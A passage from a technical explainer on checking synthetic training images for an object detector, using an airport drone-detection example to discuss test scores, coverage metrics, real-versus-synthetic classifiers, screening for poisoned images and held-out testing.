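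Runs 3 and 5 had F2 scores of 0.85 and 0.83 on the real test, compared with 0.74 for real data alone. This is weak evidence for synthetic data, because a detector that reported the object in every test image would also score 0.83. In the full collection, where only 28 of 1,296 real images show the object, the same detector would score about 0.10.

Run 1 has the best PR AUC on real images but the worst F2, at 0.17. Its validation data, which developers use to choose settings such as the threshold, was entirely synthetic. The threshold was therefore probably far too high for real images, because the network seems to have given them lower probabilities. With a lower threshold, the same network could have reached an F2 of at least 0.83 on an evenly split test. The low F2 is a good reason not to use synthetic data to choose a threshold, but it doesn't show that the network learned nothing from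 the synthetic images.

Every run that included synthetic images had a higher PR AUC on real images than the run without them, but this is only weak evidence because there were so few test images. Even if all 17 remaining images with the object were in the test set, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

The separation of real from synthetic images in the embeddings is also ambiguous, because it shows that the network could tell the sources apart but not that it used the difference as a shortcut. In run 4, each source supplied about equal numbers of both classes, so whether an image was synthetic would not have helped the network predict its label.

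The most reliable finding is the gap between test results on synthetic and real images. Three of the runs had a PR AUC of 1.00 on synthetic images and 0.62 to 0.72 on real ones.

Thales suggests that a diffusion model would probably have worked better than its GAN, but it did not try one.

### Step 1: record where everything came from

Collins, Clay and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic data is not a shortcut*, turn the study into six recommendations:

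- define good data by what the system has to do
- measure how synthetic and real data differ
- compare results on real and synthetic tests
- check for shortcuts
- make the checks repeatable
- be open about limitations

Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* adds that developers should design the checks around the known faults of their generation method. These checks don't cover where the data came from or whether someone has poisoned it. A developer concerned about attackers needs to check both, and could follow the steps below in order.

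Before it trains a generator, repaints a render or makes an altered copy, the airport should set aside the real photographs it will use for testing. If it flips and darkens all 200 photographs and then picks test pictures at random, the training set will contain another version of nearly every test picture, and the detector's score will partly reflect how well it memorized those photographs.

An airport that trains a model on synthetic pictures should record the photographs, software, 3D models, settings and random seeds used to make each one, and the name of anyone who rejected pictures. If a supplier's material turns out to be bad, the airport can then trace the pictures made with it. The airport should also keep hashes of the finished files so that it can detect later changes.

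Records don't show whether a trusted source was already poisoned, and they rarely cover the training data of a downloaded generator.

### Step 2: measure what the dataset covers

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, propose separate scores for realism, variety and copying. Let $S_r^{\alpha}$ be the smallest region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the real pictures, so that it holds the most typical ones and leaves out the oddities. Let $S_g^{\beta}$ be the same for generated pictures. Then

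$$P_\alpha = \Pr[\text{generated picture} \in S_r^{\alpha}], \qquad R_\beta = \Pr[\text{real picture} \in S_g^{\beta}].$$

α-precision measures the realism of the synthetic data, and β-recall measures its variety. If the real and synthetic distributions are identical, $P_\alpha = \alpha$ and $R_\beta = \beta$ for all values of α and β.

Suppose 10% of real pictures show fog but only 0.1% of generated ones do. Ordinary recall would still be perfect, because the generator can produce fog. But nearly all of the most typical 90% of generated pictures would show clear skies, so they would cover only about 81% of the real pictures instead of 90%, a gap that β-recall would detect.

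A generator that memorised its training pictures would do well on both scores, so Alaa and colleagues add a third, authenticity, which is the share of generated pictures that are not close copies of training pictures. As with any distance check, a high score doesn't rule out a privacy leak.

Coverage scores are least sensitive to the loss of rare objects. If an object appears in one picture in 500, omitting it from the synthetic data changes β-recall by at most 0.002. The airport could calculate the scores for drone pictures alone, but it would then have only 200 real photographs to compare with.

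Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested scores of this kind on simple artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Every score failed many of the tests, even α-precision and β-recall, which two of the three researchers had helped to devise. The researchers also wanted results to stabilise by 1,000 real examples, far more than the 28 that Thales had.

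Most of these scores compare images using features from a network trained on ImageNet's photographs. For data that looks very different from those photographs, features from a network with random parameters work better, according to *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). This probably applies to sonar images.

### Step 3: train a classifier to tell real from synthetic

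The airport can mix equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, train a classifier to separate them and test it on new pictures of both kinds. If its accuracy is $a$, then the total variation distance between the two distributions satisfies

$$TV(P,Q) \ge 2a - 1,$$

apart from sampling error. The pixel classifier of Frank and colleagues, at 75.78%, would have put the distance between real and generated faces at 0.52 or more. Their frequency classifier showed that it was really close to 1. An accuracy near 50% may therefore just mean that the classifier is too weak, so the airport should try several kinds, including one that looks at frequencies.

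High accuracy can also come from a trivial difference between the two sets. If all the photographs are JPEG files and all the renders are uncompressed, the classifier may tell them apart by compression. The airport should save both sets in the same format and size, and keep the share of drones the same in each.

A serious difference is a reason to investigate the dataset but not to reject it automatically. Frames from Grand Theft Auto V improved models for real streets even though they plainly came from a game. The test is most useful for finding what differs and checking whether a change to the generator has helped.

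Thales had too few real images of the object to run this test on them, but it had more than 1,200 real images without the object. It advises first generating empty scenes that nobody can distinguish from real ones, because adding the object is then a smaller change. A classifier could check those empty scenes.

### Step 4: screen for poison

A trigger can pass both of the previous checks because they compare synthetic pictures with real ones. If the real pictures contain the trigger, its presence in the synthetic pictures will count as realistic.

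Poison detectors sometimes work better on generated pictures than on the originals, so a team should run them on both. People should also look through a random sample of the pictures for each label. If a trigger appears in 1% of a label's pictures, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance drops to 26%.

Both figures apply only if the person would recognise the trigger. Faint patterns and triggers on correctly labelled pictures are much harder to notice, and no current screening method can show that a dataset is clean. Good records are therefore more dependable than screening, at least when the developer controls the original data.

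### Step 5: test on the real photographs set aside

The final test shows whether the detector works on real scenes, which none of the earlier steps can show. The airport should train one detector with the synthetic data and another without it, and choose each detector's threshold using real photographs outside the test set. It should also calculate the score of a detector that always reports a drone.

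Two detectors tested on the same photographs differ only where one is right and the other is wrong. If the synthetic data makes no difference, each of those photographs is equally likely to favour either detector. Suppose the new detector finds six drones that the old one missed, and misses none that the old one found. If the synthetic data made no difference, the chance of a result at least this one-sided would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. With five drones instead of six, it would be about 6%, which doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. If the new detector found six that the old one missed but missed one that the old one found, it would be 12.5%.

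The airport should report results for fog, darkness and distant drones separately. Some of these groups will contain only a few photographs. If the archive has no pictures of drones in snow, even a perfect score would not show how well the detector works in snow. The airport could fly its own drone past the camera on the next snowy day, when the runway is closed.
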